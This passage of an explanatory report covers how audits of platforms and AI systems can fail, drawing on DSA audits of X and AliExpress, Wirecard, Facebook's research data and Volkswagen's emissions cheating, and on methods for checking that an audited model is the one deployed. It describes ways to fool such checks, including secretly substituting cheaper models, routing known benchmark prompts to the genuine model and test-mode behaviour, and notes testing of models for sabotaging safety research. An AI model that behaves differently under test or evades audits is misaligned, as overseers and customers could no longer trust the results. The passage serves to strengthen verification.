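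The stated reason has some merit, because an auditor should not claim high confidence when it knows that someone else may hold contrary evidence. But a regulator could hold unseen evidence about any obligation, and an auditor can still report what its own evidence supports. FTI did this in its audit of X, which was also under investigation. It found X's risk assessment and countermeasures deficient, and added that its report was without prejudice to the Commission's proceedings. The DSA Observatory cited this as an example of how to do better. X then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the industry group, and BDO gave no conclusion on the obligations under investigation.

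FTI also declined to conclude on some points for the more ordinary reason that it lacked evidence. It could not gather enough to judge whether X handled reports of illegal content promptly and objectively, and it noted that X had withheld some material as commercially or legally privileged. Disclaimers are meant to show readers where the evidence was insufficient.

The AliExpress disclaimer gave readers no early warning on the subject that mattered most, the company's duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine* (Corder, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission fined the company €550 million over unsafe and counterfeit goods and ordered it to plan how to remedy its failure to carry out those duties. The disclaimer was not a false clean report, since KPMG had not passed AliExpress on them.

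### An audit and a regulator on the same obligation

FTI's conclusions about X's advertising repository can be compared directly with the Commission's. The DSA requires large platforms to keep a public archive of the advertisements they show, with a searchable and reliable tool for exploring it. In August 2024 FTI concluded that X had met its duty to publish a repository and had included the required information. It noted that searching might be impractical for users and recommended improvements. According to Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for three breaches, one of which was that the repository was not transparent enough or reliably accessible.

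FTI had noticed at least part of the problem, so missing evidence does not fully explain why it and the Commission reached different conclusions. FTI treated the repository's poor search function as something to improve, while the Commission treated the repository's shortcomings as a breach. The law requires a searchable and reliable tool, so the Commission's reading seems closer to the text. If the Commission is right, FTI wrongly found compliance with this obligation, even though its overall opinion was negative.

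FTI and the Commission largely agreed on another of the three breaches. The Commission found that X's paid blue checkmark deceived users, and FTI had found that X lacked sufficient controls against deceptive design, though its summary of that finding does not mention the checkmark. The remaining breach, which concerned researchers' access to data, is harder to compare. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* describes a procedure full of obstacles, while FTI's summary covers a separate route, in which researchers apply through a national regulator. FTI found X "prepared" for such requests but noted that none had arrived.

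The Commission's decision may not be final either. Elon Musk, X's owner, wants the fine overturned, and the US government has announced it will join the case, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. Even a final judgment would not quantify detection risk. The Commission investigates platforms it already suspects, so counting its disagreements with auditors would probably overstate how often auditors miss something.

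### Four levels of assurance for frontier AI

The DSA requires the same level of assurance for a platform's contact address as for its effect on elections. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. An auditor would state the level in the report so that readers know which of the company's claims the auditor checked and which it accepted without checking.

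| Level | Main work | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Tests one system for a few weeks to a few months, and reads some internal documents | Most of what the company states about its training, practices and other systems | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Spends months or more repeating a sample of the company's tests, reading decision records and interviewing staff | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
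| 3, high | Monitors the company for several years with full access to all its models | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Deception through compromised monitoring or hardware, or collusion among several parties |
| 4, very high | Verifies continuously, with hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | That the cryptography and the design of the checks are sound | Methods of evasion that the designers did not foresee |

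At level 1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor would not know whether a more skilled tester could have gotten such help from the model, or whether the company had a more dangerous model in-house. At level 2, the auditor could state that the company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and that managers had followed the release procedure for that model.

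The levels show why a single figure for detection risk can mislead. Suppose that 40 of the 200 faulty tools in the earlier example have vendors who hide the fault, and that a level 1 auditor catches three-quarters of the honest mistakes but none of the hidden faults. The auditor then misses 40 honest mistakes and all 40 hidden faults. The chance that a tool with a clean report is faulty rises from 6% to about 9% (80 out of 880), and half of the false clean reports now involve deception. Repeating the same tests more carefully would reduce only the number of honest mistakes missed.

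An auditor can also assess a model correctly but misjudge the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error". For example, a developer may protect its public chatbot well but leave the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, poorly guarded on an internal server. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the public product's safeguards. The higher levels therefore cover the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

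In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged level 1 to be the highest level in current practice. Most outside assessments still relied on public information and public products. Developers that gave outsiders more access negotiated confidential contracts individually, and could influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Some very recent assessments had reached level 1, although accountants in other fields might not call such work an audit. Level 2 required more standard methods and better ways to protect trade secrets, which Brundage and colleagues thought achievable by mid-2026. They recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

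Levels 3 and 4 need tools that do not yet work at the required scale. To rule out a large secret training run, an auditor would have to account for nearly all of a developer's computing power, using logs the developer cannot forge. Engineers have tried one system for testing that protects both parties, with the developer Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. Level 4 would also require checking the chips, including taking some apart to look for tampering.

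Level 3 audits also face organisational obstacles, because the auditor would need the authority to examine anything in the company for years and an income from somewhere other than the auditee. Brundage and colleagues thought that, with significant investment, level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but they called both dates uncertain. Their cost estimates are equally rough, at $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels.

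### When a conclusion expires

Suppose the vendor updates the hiring tool every week after the audit, and each update has a 1% chance of introducing a material failure that nobody repairs. The chance that the supermarket chain is using a tool with a material failure would rise from 6% on the day of the clean report to about 28% after six months and 44% after a year. The 1% is invented, but the example shows how quickly small changes can erode the assurance that a careful audit provided.

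Under the DSA, each audit must cover a period that starts where the previous one ended, so that no months go unexamined. But each report covers only a past period. The second audit report from X (2025) covers the period up to 30 June 2025, and the platforms published that round of reports in late November, so its newest evidence was about five months old on publication and would be about 17 months old by the time a third report was due. A platform can also change during an audit. X added a setting to one of its recommender systems too late for FTI to test it properly.

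Brundage and colleagues propose checking things more often the faster they change. Auditors would review what changes slowly, such as a company's management and safety culture, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would monitor the system's behaviour continuously. A certificate would lapse after any material change to the model version, the safety settings or the way customers access the system.

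Aviation and information security already use versions of this arrangement, but AI developers change their products much more often, and nobody has agreed on how large a change should cancel a report. If every small update did, the chain could never rely on a report for more than a few days, but the vendor could change the tool's behaviour substantially and keep its certificate if only a completely new model did.

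The auditor of a hiring tool could state when the audit's conclusion would stop applying, in terms the buyer can check. For example, the conclusion might lapse if the vendor retrains the model or changes the score an applicant needs. It might also lapse if, across 1,000 applicants of each sex, the recommendation rate for women falls more than five percentage points below the rate for men. The buyer would need the vendor to disclose retraining, but could calculate the rates from its own hiring records.

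## Whether the company's evidence is true and complete

However thorough the auditor is, the conclusion depends on evidence that mostly comes from the company being audited. That evidence is correct if everything the company provided is true, and complete if the company left out nothing relevant. For example, logs would be incorrect if they included a recommendation that the hiring tool never made, and incomplete if they were accurate but covered only four of five regions.

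Correctness is easier to check than completeness because the auditor can pick any record in the file and compare it with the application, contract or bank account it describes. To find a record that is missing from the file, the auditor needs a second source that ought to list the same items, and some reason to think that source doesn't have the same gap.

KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) gives a small example of evidence that investigators could not confirm was complete. The accounting firm was investigating Wirecard, a German payments company, after press allegations that it had invented revenue. Wirecard said its management board kept no minutes, so KPMG worked from a list of the board's resolutions for 2015 to 2018. Wirecard then supplied a resolution that was not on the list, and KPMG concluded that it could not judge whether the list was complete.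 Even if every resolution Wirecard supplied had been on the list, others could still have been missing.

### Fifty missing applicants

Suppose 400 women and 400 men apply for jobs at the supermarket chain, and the tool selects 120 of the women and 160 of the men for interview. The selection rates are 30% and 40%. The impact ratio, which bias audits under New York's hiring law also report, divides the lower rate by the higher:

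**0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75**

Under a long-standing rule of thumb in US employment guidance, a ratio below four-fifths (0.80) is a sign that a selection method may be disadvantaging a group. This tool's ratio is below that threshold.

If the records of 50 rejected women are missing from the auditor's file, the women's rate becomes 120 out of 350, or 34.3%. The ratio rises to 0.86 and the tool passes. The auditor could compare all 750 remaining records with the original applications without finding an error. Omitting the records of only 25 rejected women, about 3% of all applicants, would be enough to raise the ratio to exactly 0.80.

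The omission could be an accident. For example, an export might drop everyone who deleted their account after a rejection, and more women than men might have deleted theirs. The auditor sees the same ratio either way.

The easiest way to find missing records is to compare counts. If the chain's own website received 800 applications and the vendor's file holds 750, the auditor knows that 50 are missing without reading any of them. Accountants call the website's count a "control total". It has to come from someone other than the vendor, and it detects only a difference in number, so it would not reveal a faulty export that dropped the records of 50 rejected women and duplicated 50 others.

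### Sampling and tracing

Auditors usually read a sample. If a failure occurs in 1% of records, a randomly drawn record has a 99% chance of being sound. The chance that 299 such records are all sound is:

**0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05**

If 1% of records contain a failure, a random sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If the auditor finds none, the failure rate is probably below 1%, but it may not be zero. This assumes the auditor recognises every failure in the sample. An auditor who recognises only half of them would need 598 records to have the same chance of finding one.

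If someone removes every failure from the records before the audit, the auditor will find none, even by reading the whole file. If someone removes nine in ten, the auditor would need to read about 3,000 records instead of 299 to have a 95% chance of finding one of the rest. The calculation also requires a random sample, so it fails if the vendor chooses the records.

What the auditor can test also depends on where the sample comes from. The auditor can test whether the vendor's summary is correct by sampling applicants from it and checking the raw logs to see whether each one exists and received the reported result. Testing whether the summary is complete requires a sample from the raw logs instead, which the auditor compares with the summary to see whether the vendor counted everyone who applied.

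In the example, 50 of the 800 applicants in the logs, or 6.25%, are missing from the file. If an auditor draws 47 applicants at random from the logs and looks for each one in the file, the chance of finding at least one missing is over 95%. An auditor who starts only from the file can't find the omission, because the missing applicants aren't there to be checked.

The raw logs can also have gaps, and security features don't necessarily reveal them. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) write in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that "Integrity is not coverage". They cite a provider of verification tools that took digital fingerprints of pages at 3,413 public web addresses. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The provider had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read only part of the page. In 74 of those cases,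 the tool had stopped reading at exactly its size limit of 8,388,608 bytes, so it had produced valid fingerprints of incomplete pages.

A matching total may prove little. In the same data, 294 of the 298 pages whose fingerprint changed between readings were the same length as before, so a check that compared only lengths would have missed nearly every change.

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that each important record include a statement of scope, setting out whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what was excluded and why. Without that statement, the auditor may draw conclusions only about the part observed. The hiring vendor might declare that its file covers every application the chain received from January to June, except those from people who later deleted their accounts. The vendor could lie, but the claim would be specific enough for the chain to check against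 its own records. An honest vendor might discover its export fault while writing the statement.

### The dataset Facebook gave to researchers

Facebook would have benefited from such a check when it shared data with academics through Social Science One, a partnership set up in 2018 to let outsiders study the platform's effect on elections and democracy. In 2020 Facebook released figures on how people had viewed and shared tens of millions of web links, which researchers used to study questions such as who sees misinformation.

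In September 2021 Facebook told the researchers that the US figures left out roughly half of its US users. The missing users had shown too little political interest for Facebook to assign them a political leaning. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error. The omission was especially damaging because the remaining data mostly covered Americans who cared about politics, which skewed any estimate of how much political content Americans saw.

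Facebook had also added random noise to the figures to protect users' privacy. Noise tends to average out over large numbers, and researchers can adjust for it if they know its size. But they did not know about the omission, so they could not adjust for it, and a larger dataset with the same gap would have made them more confident in the wrong answer.

Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the error when he compared the research data with Facebook's published report on its most widely viewed content and the two did not match. Brundage and colleagues recommend this kind of structured comparison between public and private documents to guard against selective disclosure. In this case the comparison revealed the error, but more than a year after the data was released.

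A control total would have caught the error sooner. The researchers couldn't calculate one because they had received totals for each link, not a list of users. Facebook could have counted the US users included in the dataset and compared that number with its total number of US users. An outside auditor with access to the process that produced the data could have done the same before the release.

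### Records made at the time

A test result logged on the day is usually more reliable than one reconstructed a year later, because the person reconstructing it knows what the auditor is asking and may remember the result as better than it was. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight of AI begins too late without independent verification and records made at the time.

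The auditor still has to establish when the record was made. Wirecard told KPMG that it had no formal minutes of the quarterly meetings in 2016 and 2017 where it agreed figures with its business partners. On 23 April 2020, four days before KPMG's report, Wirecard's regular auditor, EY, supplied minutes for those years. KPMG said it had no time to check whether they were authentic. An auditor in that position should ask who wrote the minutes and look for earlier copies in backups or old emails.

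Ghanem and Al-Bander grade records by who could have altered them without detection. An AI system's own account of what it did gets the lowest grade. Logs held by the company rank one step higher because the system can't rewrite them, though the company can. The next grade is for records whose fingerprints the company lodges with an outside witness as it makes them, so that later changes show. The witness still can't tell whether an entry was true when the company made it. The highest grade requires proof of which software produced the record, including which model ran.

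For the hiring tool, the most useful contemporaneous record might be a list of every test the vendor starts, with each entry made before anyone knows the result. Suppose the tool has a 30% chance of passing a bias test each time the vendor runs it on a fresh sample. After ten runs, it has about a 97% chance of passing at least once. If the vendor reports only one passing run, that result is true, but the list would also show the other nine runs.

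### Wirecard's missing cash

Auditors have long checked a company's claims with outside sources. If a company claims to have money in the bank, the auditor asks the bank. The auditor should find the bank's contact details independently and receive the reply directly, because the company could alter or fake a reply that passes through it.

Wirecard said that partner companies abroad processed card payments for customers it had referred to them. According to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*, this business produced half of Wirecard's revenue and all of its profits on paper. Much of the money supposedly sat in escrow accounts, which a trustee managed as security against the partners' losses.

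For 2016 to 2018, KPMG could trace €85 million of the partners' payments to bank statements, all from Wirecard's own banking subsidiary. About €1 billion more had supposedly gone into the escrow accounts, but KPMG had only the trustee's word for this. The trustee had ended its relationship with Wirecard and no longer answered the company's enquiries.

EY had accepted similar evidence for years. People with first-hand knowledge told the Financial Times that between 2016 and 2018 EY relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard instead of checking directly with OCBC, the Singapore bank said to hold the money (*EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*, The Irish Times). OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account there (Fortune, 2020). Asking OCBC directly would therefore very probably have exposed the problem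 years earlier.

Wirecard did not own the trustee, so EY might have regarded it as an outside source. But The Irish Times (2023) reported from the trial in Munich that a former Wirecard manager testified to making false bank statements and confirmations in the trustee's name, which the trustee then sent to EY. Earlier, the trustee had sent two replies on the same day, and only the second confirmed the €150 million that Wirecard had reported. That discrepancy was a good reason to call the bank. KPMG saw no evidence that Wirecard had ever assessed the trustee's reliability or possible conflicts of interest.

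Wirecard's records were also fairly consistent with one another, which shows that consistency proves little. KPMG could at least partly check the calculations and contract terms for about 75% of the revenue from the partners. It found differences of only €5 million but could not say whether the revenue existed. Wirecard later supplied more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019. In an interim analysis, KPMG found no material mismatch with the accounts and no significant reason to doubt that the data were authentic, but it stressed that the work was unfinished.

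KPMG had seen confirmations from two banks dated March 2020, but it insisted on getting them directly from the responsible offices at the banks. The pandemic delayed this, and KPMG declined to vouch for the confirmations in the meantime. Banks in the Philippines then told EY that the account statements it had seen were spurious, Fortune reported. In June EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts because it lacked evidence for €1.9 billion, about a quarter of the balance sheet, according to the South China Morning Post's *German payments firm Wirecard shares plunge as auditor finds US$2.1 billion missing*. Wirecard announced on 22 June 2020 that the money was missing, according to a review by ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority.

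EY said that this was an elaborate fraud involving several parties around the world, and that even the most robust audit might not uncover such a fraud. That is true of some frauds, and a dishonest trustee can deceive an auditor who asks only the trustee. But EY's defence is less persuasive for the years in which it reportedly did not ask the bank. Alexander Geschonneck, who led KPMG's investigation, told German MPs that his team's work "was not rocket science", according to the NZ Herald. In March 2023 Germany's Auditor Oversight Body (2023) found breaches of professional duty in the 2016 to 2018 audits. It fined the audit firm, which the law did not allow it to name, €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, such as listed companies and banks. The firm could appeal.

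Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, says he was a victim of the fraud, but the judges called that account untenable in September 2026, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). The court expects to give its verdict in the criminal case against him and two co-defendants on 14 January 2027, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026).

Outsiders hold some of the facts an auditor needs, although none can confirm how an AI company's model behaves the way a bank can confirm an account balance. The supermarket chain knows who applied. A cloud provider knows how much computing power it sold to a developer, and an auditor can compare that amount with the training runs the developer has listed. The auditor should check whether each outsider has its own records or is repeating what the company told it.

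### Repeating the company's tests

An auditor who reruns the vendor's bias test can catch false results and many passes that were due to luck. A tool that passes only 30% of the time would pass five fresh runs in a row about once in 400 attempts. Brundage and colleagues expect a level 2 audit to detect cherry-picked results. They also want auditors to work where the company cannot watch or influence the tests, so that it can't prepare its model for them.

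A repeated test can also repeat the original mistake if the auditor uses the same faulty file, as with the missing fifth region. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that even a simple checking program without AI inherits the faults of any connection it reads the data through. The auditor should therefore take the data from an earlier point, such as the website that received the applications.

A similar problem arises when both sides use AI to grade the results. If two graders each miss a fraction *p* of faults, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that both miss a given fault is:

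**p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)**

If two graders each miss 10% of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of faults get past both. If their mistakes coincide perfectly, 10% get past both, and the second grader adds nothing. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges would have. This implies a correlation of about 0.44, at which about 5% of faults would get past both graders. The judges in that experiment were not auditing anything, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it is still a good reason to have a person, or a fixed rule where one exists, check the results that matter most.

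### Interviews and whistleblowers

Employees may know about a gap that all of the vendor's records share. The auditor can separately ask the data scientist, the product owner and the support staff the same factual questions, such as which regions were in the test data, how many times the team ran the test, and who complained. If the data scientist says four regions and the product owner says five, the auditor knows which file to request next. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors interview staff across safety, security, policy and product teams, partly to learn how companies make decisions in practice.

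People misremember, and a nervous employee may repeat the official account, so interviews are more useful for finding evidence than as a substitute for it. Difficulty arranging an interview can also be informative. KPMG reported that Wirecard repeatedly postponed agreed interviews with key staff. Whatever the reason, the delays gave those staff more time to prepare.

Whistleblowers can describe what is missing from every record the auditor sees. KPMG's report quotes a May 2019 Financial Times article in which a whistleblower said that cash flows did not appear to match the business booked through Wirecard's Dubai subsidiary. The article appeared more than a year before the company admitted the money was missing. Wirecard also had an internal whistleblowing system, but when KPMG finished its investigation, the company told it that the system had received no reports.

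Employees may not trust a reporting channel that their employer runs, so an auditor should not treat a lack of reports as evidence that nothing is wrong. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels and, at the highest level of assurance, payments to people who reveal hidden computing power. Payments could attract false reports, and an honest whistleblower can be wrong. But an auditor can act on the Dubai tip without believing it, because the tip identifies a subsidiary, and the auditor can check the subsidiary's cash with its banks.

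### Facebook's privacy assessment

In 2012 Facebook settled a privacy case with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which ordered it to get an independent assessment of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. The accounting firm PwC assessed the period from February 2015 to February 2017 and concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance.

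In December 2015, midway through that period, The Guardian reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had used data on Facebook users that an academic had collected through a personality quiz. Facebook asked those involved to delete the data. The affair became a scandal in March 2018, and Facebook then estimated that the quiz might have exposed data on up to 87 million people, most of whom had never taken it. The FTC published PwC's report with parts blacked out, so readers can't tell how much PwC knew about the incident from the published version.

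Forward tracing from an outside source would have alerted the assessor to the incident. An assessor could have listed the press reports of data misuse during the two years and checked for each one in Facebook's record of privacy incidents. If Facebook had recorded this incident, the assessor could have examined how the company verified that the data were gone. If it had not, the omission would have been a finding. The assessor would probably also have learned of the incident by separately interviewing the staff who policed outside apps.

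Knowing about the incident might not have changed PwC's conclusion. The academic had collected most of the data in 2014, before the period began, and an assessor could have judged that Facebook had since tightened its rules for apps. But readers would have learned that Facebook had lost control of data on millions of people and had relied largely on written assurances from the holders that they had deleted it.

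In 2019 the FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook for violating the 2012 order and changed the terms of the assessments. The assessor now has to gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and may not rely primarily on what Facebook's management asserts. The new order also forbids Facebook from misleading the assessor and allows the FTC to remove the assessor.

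## Whether the audited system is the one in use

An auditor can have true and complete records of a hiring tool that the supermarket chain is not using. The vendor might give the auditor version 4 and sell the chain a cheaper variant, or sell the chain version 4 and update it a month later. Even if the chain uses the version the auditor tested, the tool may behave differently during a test than in normal use.

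### One name, two models

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model that anyone could download. The announcement cited a score of 1417, which was second place on LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. But the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", which Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. Meta mentioned this in the announcement, though LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

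LMArena was not auditing Meta, and nobody faked a vote. The leaderboard was accurate about a model that its readers could not get.

Mismatches also arise from ordinary business decisions. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, examined firms that rent out access to two openly available models. It classified 36 endpoints, the addresses where customers send requests. Ten used heavily compressed copies of the model, added their own instructions to each request, or ignored the customer's setting for how random the answers should be. Some of these firms disclosed what they did, but an auditor at one endpoint and a customer at another could still be using noticeably different systems under the same name.

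A developer may also change a model between testing and release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested pre-release snapshots of two Anthropic models for their tendency to sabotage safety research. Such results apply to the released model only if the developer made no relevant changes after the test. Readers usually cannot check this because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test.

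### Volkswagen's test mode

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests. Regulators tested cars in a laboratory, on rollers, following a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected this routine from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. It ran the emissions controls fully during a test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

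Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy in 2014 by fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by 5 to 20. The company blamed technical problems for more than a year before admitting the deception.

The laboratory measurements were correct, and the cars tested ran the same software as the cars on sale, so an inspector comparing the two copies would have found no difference. Most technical checks for AI systems make that kind of comparison. They can catch a vendor that swaps in a different model, but not one whose model has a built-in test mode.

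### Fingerprinting the model

The simplest check is a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of the file that holds the model's weights. The auditor computes the hash when testing the model and prints it in the report. Anyone who later has a weights file can compute its hash, and a match shows that the file is identical to the one the auditor tested.

A mismatch doesn't show how much the system has changed, because harmless rounding of the weights alters the fingerprint as much as retraining does. A match shows only that the fingerprinted files are the same. If the hiring vendor raises the passing score from 70 to 80, the model file stays the same but the tool recommends different people. The auditor should therefore also fingerprint the settings, the model's instructions and any filters.

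If the tool runs on the vendor's servers, the supermarket chain never holds the model file, so it can't compute the fingerprint itself. The vendor could send it the fingerprint of the audited model while running a different one.

### Signed records from a secure processor

Some processors can run a program in an "enclave", a sealed area that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used one to tie the fingerprint to the computation:

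1. The processor starts a published program in the enclave and signs a statement of which program it started. The signing key never leaves the hardware.
2. The developer and the auditor check that signature. The developer then sends the model in encrypted form, and the auditor sends the test code and questions, so neither has to show its material to the other.
3. The enclave fingerprints everything it received, runs the test, and signs a record that joins the fingerprints to the result. The record goes into a public log.
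4. When a customer later uses the system, another enclave loads the model only if its fingerprint matches the log. Each answer comes with a signed record linking it to the audited model and its result.

The last step would help the supermarket chain because a vendor that updated the tool would have to either rerun the test or stop sending valid records.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights, on 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. Processing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip. At those rates, testing a hiring tool on 10,000 applications of 1,000 tokens each would cost $580 instead of $12. It would take one machine about 63 days instead of 14 hours. Most of the difference arose because the enclave had no graphics chip. With graphics chips that support secure processing,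 Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about five times.

Everyone involved still has to trust the hardware's maker, which in this prototype was Amazon Web Services. Researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. Running the same audit on hardware from several makers would make results harder to forge, but a single compromised enclave could then leak the model.

The prototype also had to use a compressed copy of the model. The copy answered 51.4% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to lower precision and a shorter context. They propose having an enclave certify that a compressed copy came from the full model, so that an audit of the copy can stand as "a valid approximation". This seems too generous, because the certificate would prove only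 where the copy came from, and a 7.5-point gap is reason enough to test the full model too.

### Proofs about a hidden model

A zero-knowledge proof does a similar job using mathematics instead of a trusted chip. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a procedure in which the provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. The auditor then sends an input and receives an output with a proof that it came from running the committed model on that input. A provider that used other weights would have practically no chance of producing a proof that passes the auditor's check.

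The proof can also cover a test result. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the statement to be proved includes the test sequences, the commitment to the model and the claimed score. The auditor learns that the committed model satisfies the statement, but learns nothing else about its weights.

These proofs are slow to make. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an existing system, zkLLM, on a model with seven billion weights. zkLLM took 388 seconds to make a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it. *DiFR* (2025) cites another system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model of the same size. It also repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights would take 18 days, plus 23 days for the commitments.

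At those speeds, proofs are too slow for live chat but could still work for some audits. If a hiring tool needed one 388-second proof per application, a single machine could prove the scores of 2,000 applicants in nine days, and the auditor could check them all in under an hour and a half. *Towards Verifiable AI* also offers a much lighter method, whose proofs take about 12 milliseconds to check. However, these proofs are 3.4 megabytes rather than 183 kilobytes, and they reveal some of the model's weights, which a developer may not accept. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a design that can support a model with 671 billion weights while keeping proof size and checking time constant.

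A proof covers only the request it came with, so a vendor could run the audited model when the auditor asks for a proof and a cheaper model the rest of the time. The chain can prevent this by waiting until it has the answers, then demanding proofs for randomly chosen requests. If the vendor diverted 10% of requests to the cheaper model, a random sample of 29 would have a 95% chance of including at least one for which it could not produce a proof.

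### Comparing outputs from outside

Enclaves and proofs both need the provider's help. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outside auditors of commercial language models typically see only a fixed user interface, so they have to judge from the model's answers.

Auditors can't reliably identify a model by asking it what it is. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, put such questions to four models, which named at most their family and developer. Asked about their size or compression, the models answered correctly less than 5% of the time. Models told to claim another identity usually did so. Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell a model's writing from that of its compressed copy. The classifiers were right about 50% of the time, the same as guessing, although earlier work with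 the same set-up had reached about 98% when telling entirely different models apart.

An auditor can statistically compare two endpoints, such as the one tested in the audit and the one customers use. The auditor sends both the same prompts and measures how much the two sets of answers differ. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers between the sets, measuring the difference each time. If the original difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the endpoints probably run different systems. When Cai and colleagues tried this on smaller models and their compressed copies, it detected the substitution less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5% of the time, which is the rate expected from false alarms alone.

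*API-TAIL* uses a more sensitive test, but the auditor needs a copy of the claimed model. For each answer, the auditor calculates how surprising the words are under that model:

**z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation**

Honest providers use different settings, which tend to make all their answers slightly more or less surprising. The test first adjusts for this shift across the whole batch, then counts the answers that still have a *z* above 3. It flags the endpoint if that count is higher than the claimed model would produce under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

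One check used 200 requests and cost less than $0.16 in fees. Across 26 honest endpoints, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. To measure detection, the researchers simulated providers that secretly answered 10% of requests with another model:

| Claimed model | Substitute | Detected, short answers | Detected, longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
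| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The test is very good at detecting a model from another family but unreliable at detecting the previous release of the same model. In one case it detected nothing, even with twice as many requests. This is a serious weakness for checking audits, because a likely source of mismatch is a vendor leaving some customers on last year's version or quietly returning to it.

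A flagged endpoint is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove fraud. At the highest false alarm rate, a customer who tested an honest provider every week would get three or four false alarms a year. Outsiders can't run this test on closed models because the developers don't release the weights.

A dishonest provider can also defeat comparisons that use known questions. Cai and colleagues describe how it could recognise prompts from public benchmarks, send those to the genuine model, and send all other prompts to the cheaper one. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests in a similar way. Auditors can make their tests harder to detect by writing new prompts that resemble ordinary requests and sending them from ordinary accounts.

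### Genuine tests of the wrong thing

If an enclave signs the record of the bias test, the fingerprint matches, and every recommendation the chain receives comes with a valid proof, the chain knows that this model got this result on this test. The test may still be too narrow for how the chain uses the tool.

Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that good evidence in a badly designed audit produces only "well-attested irrelevance". For example, anyone can verify that the model in the enclave experiment scored 51.4% on MMLU, but MMLU tests general knowledge, so an employer can't use the score to judge whether a hiring tool is fair. A signed record might even mislead buyers, since they may see a valid signature and not ask what the test measured. Buyers who do ask may not get a full answer if the auditor keeps the questions secret to stop developers from training on them.

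### When a model suspects a test

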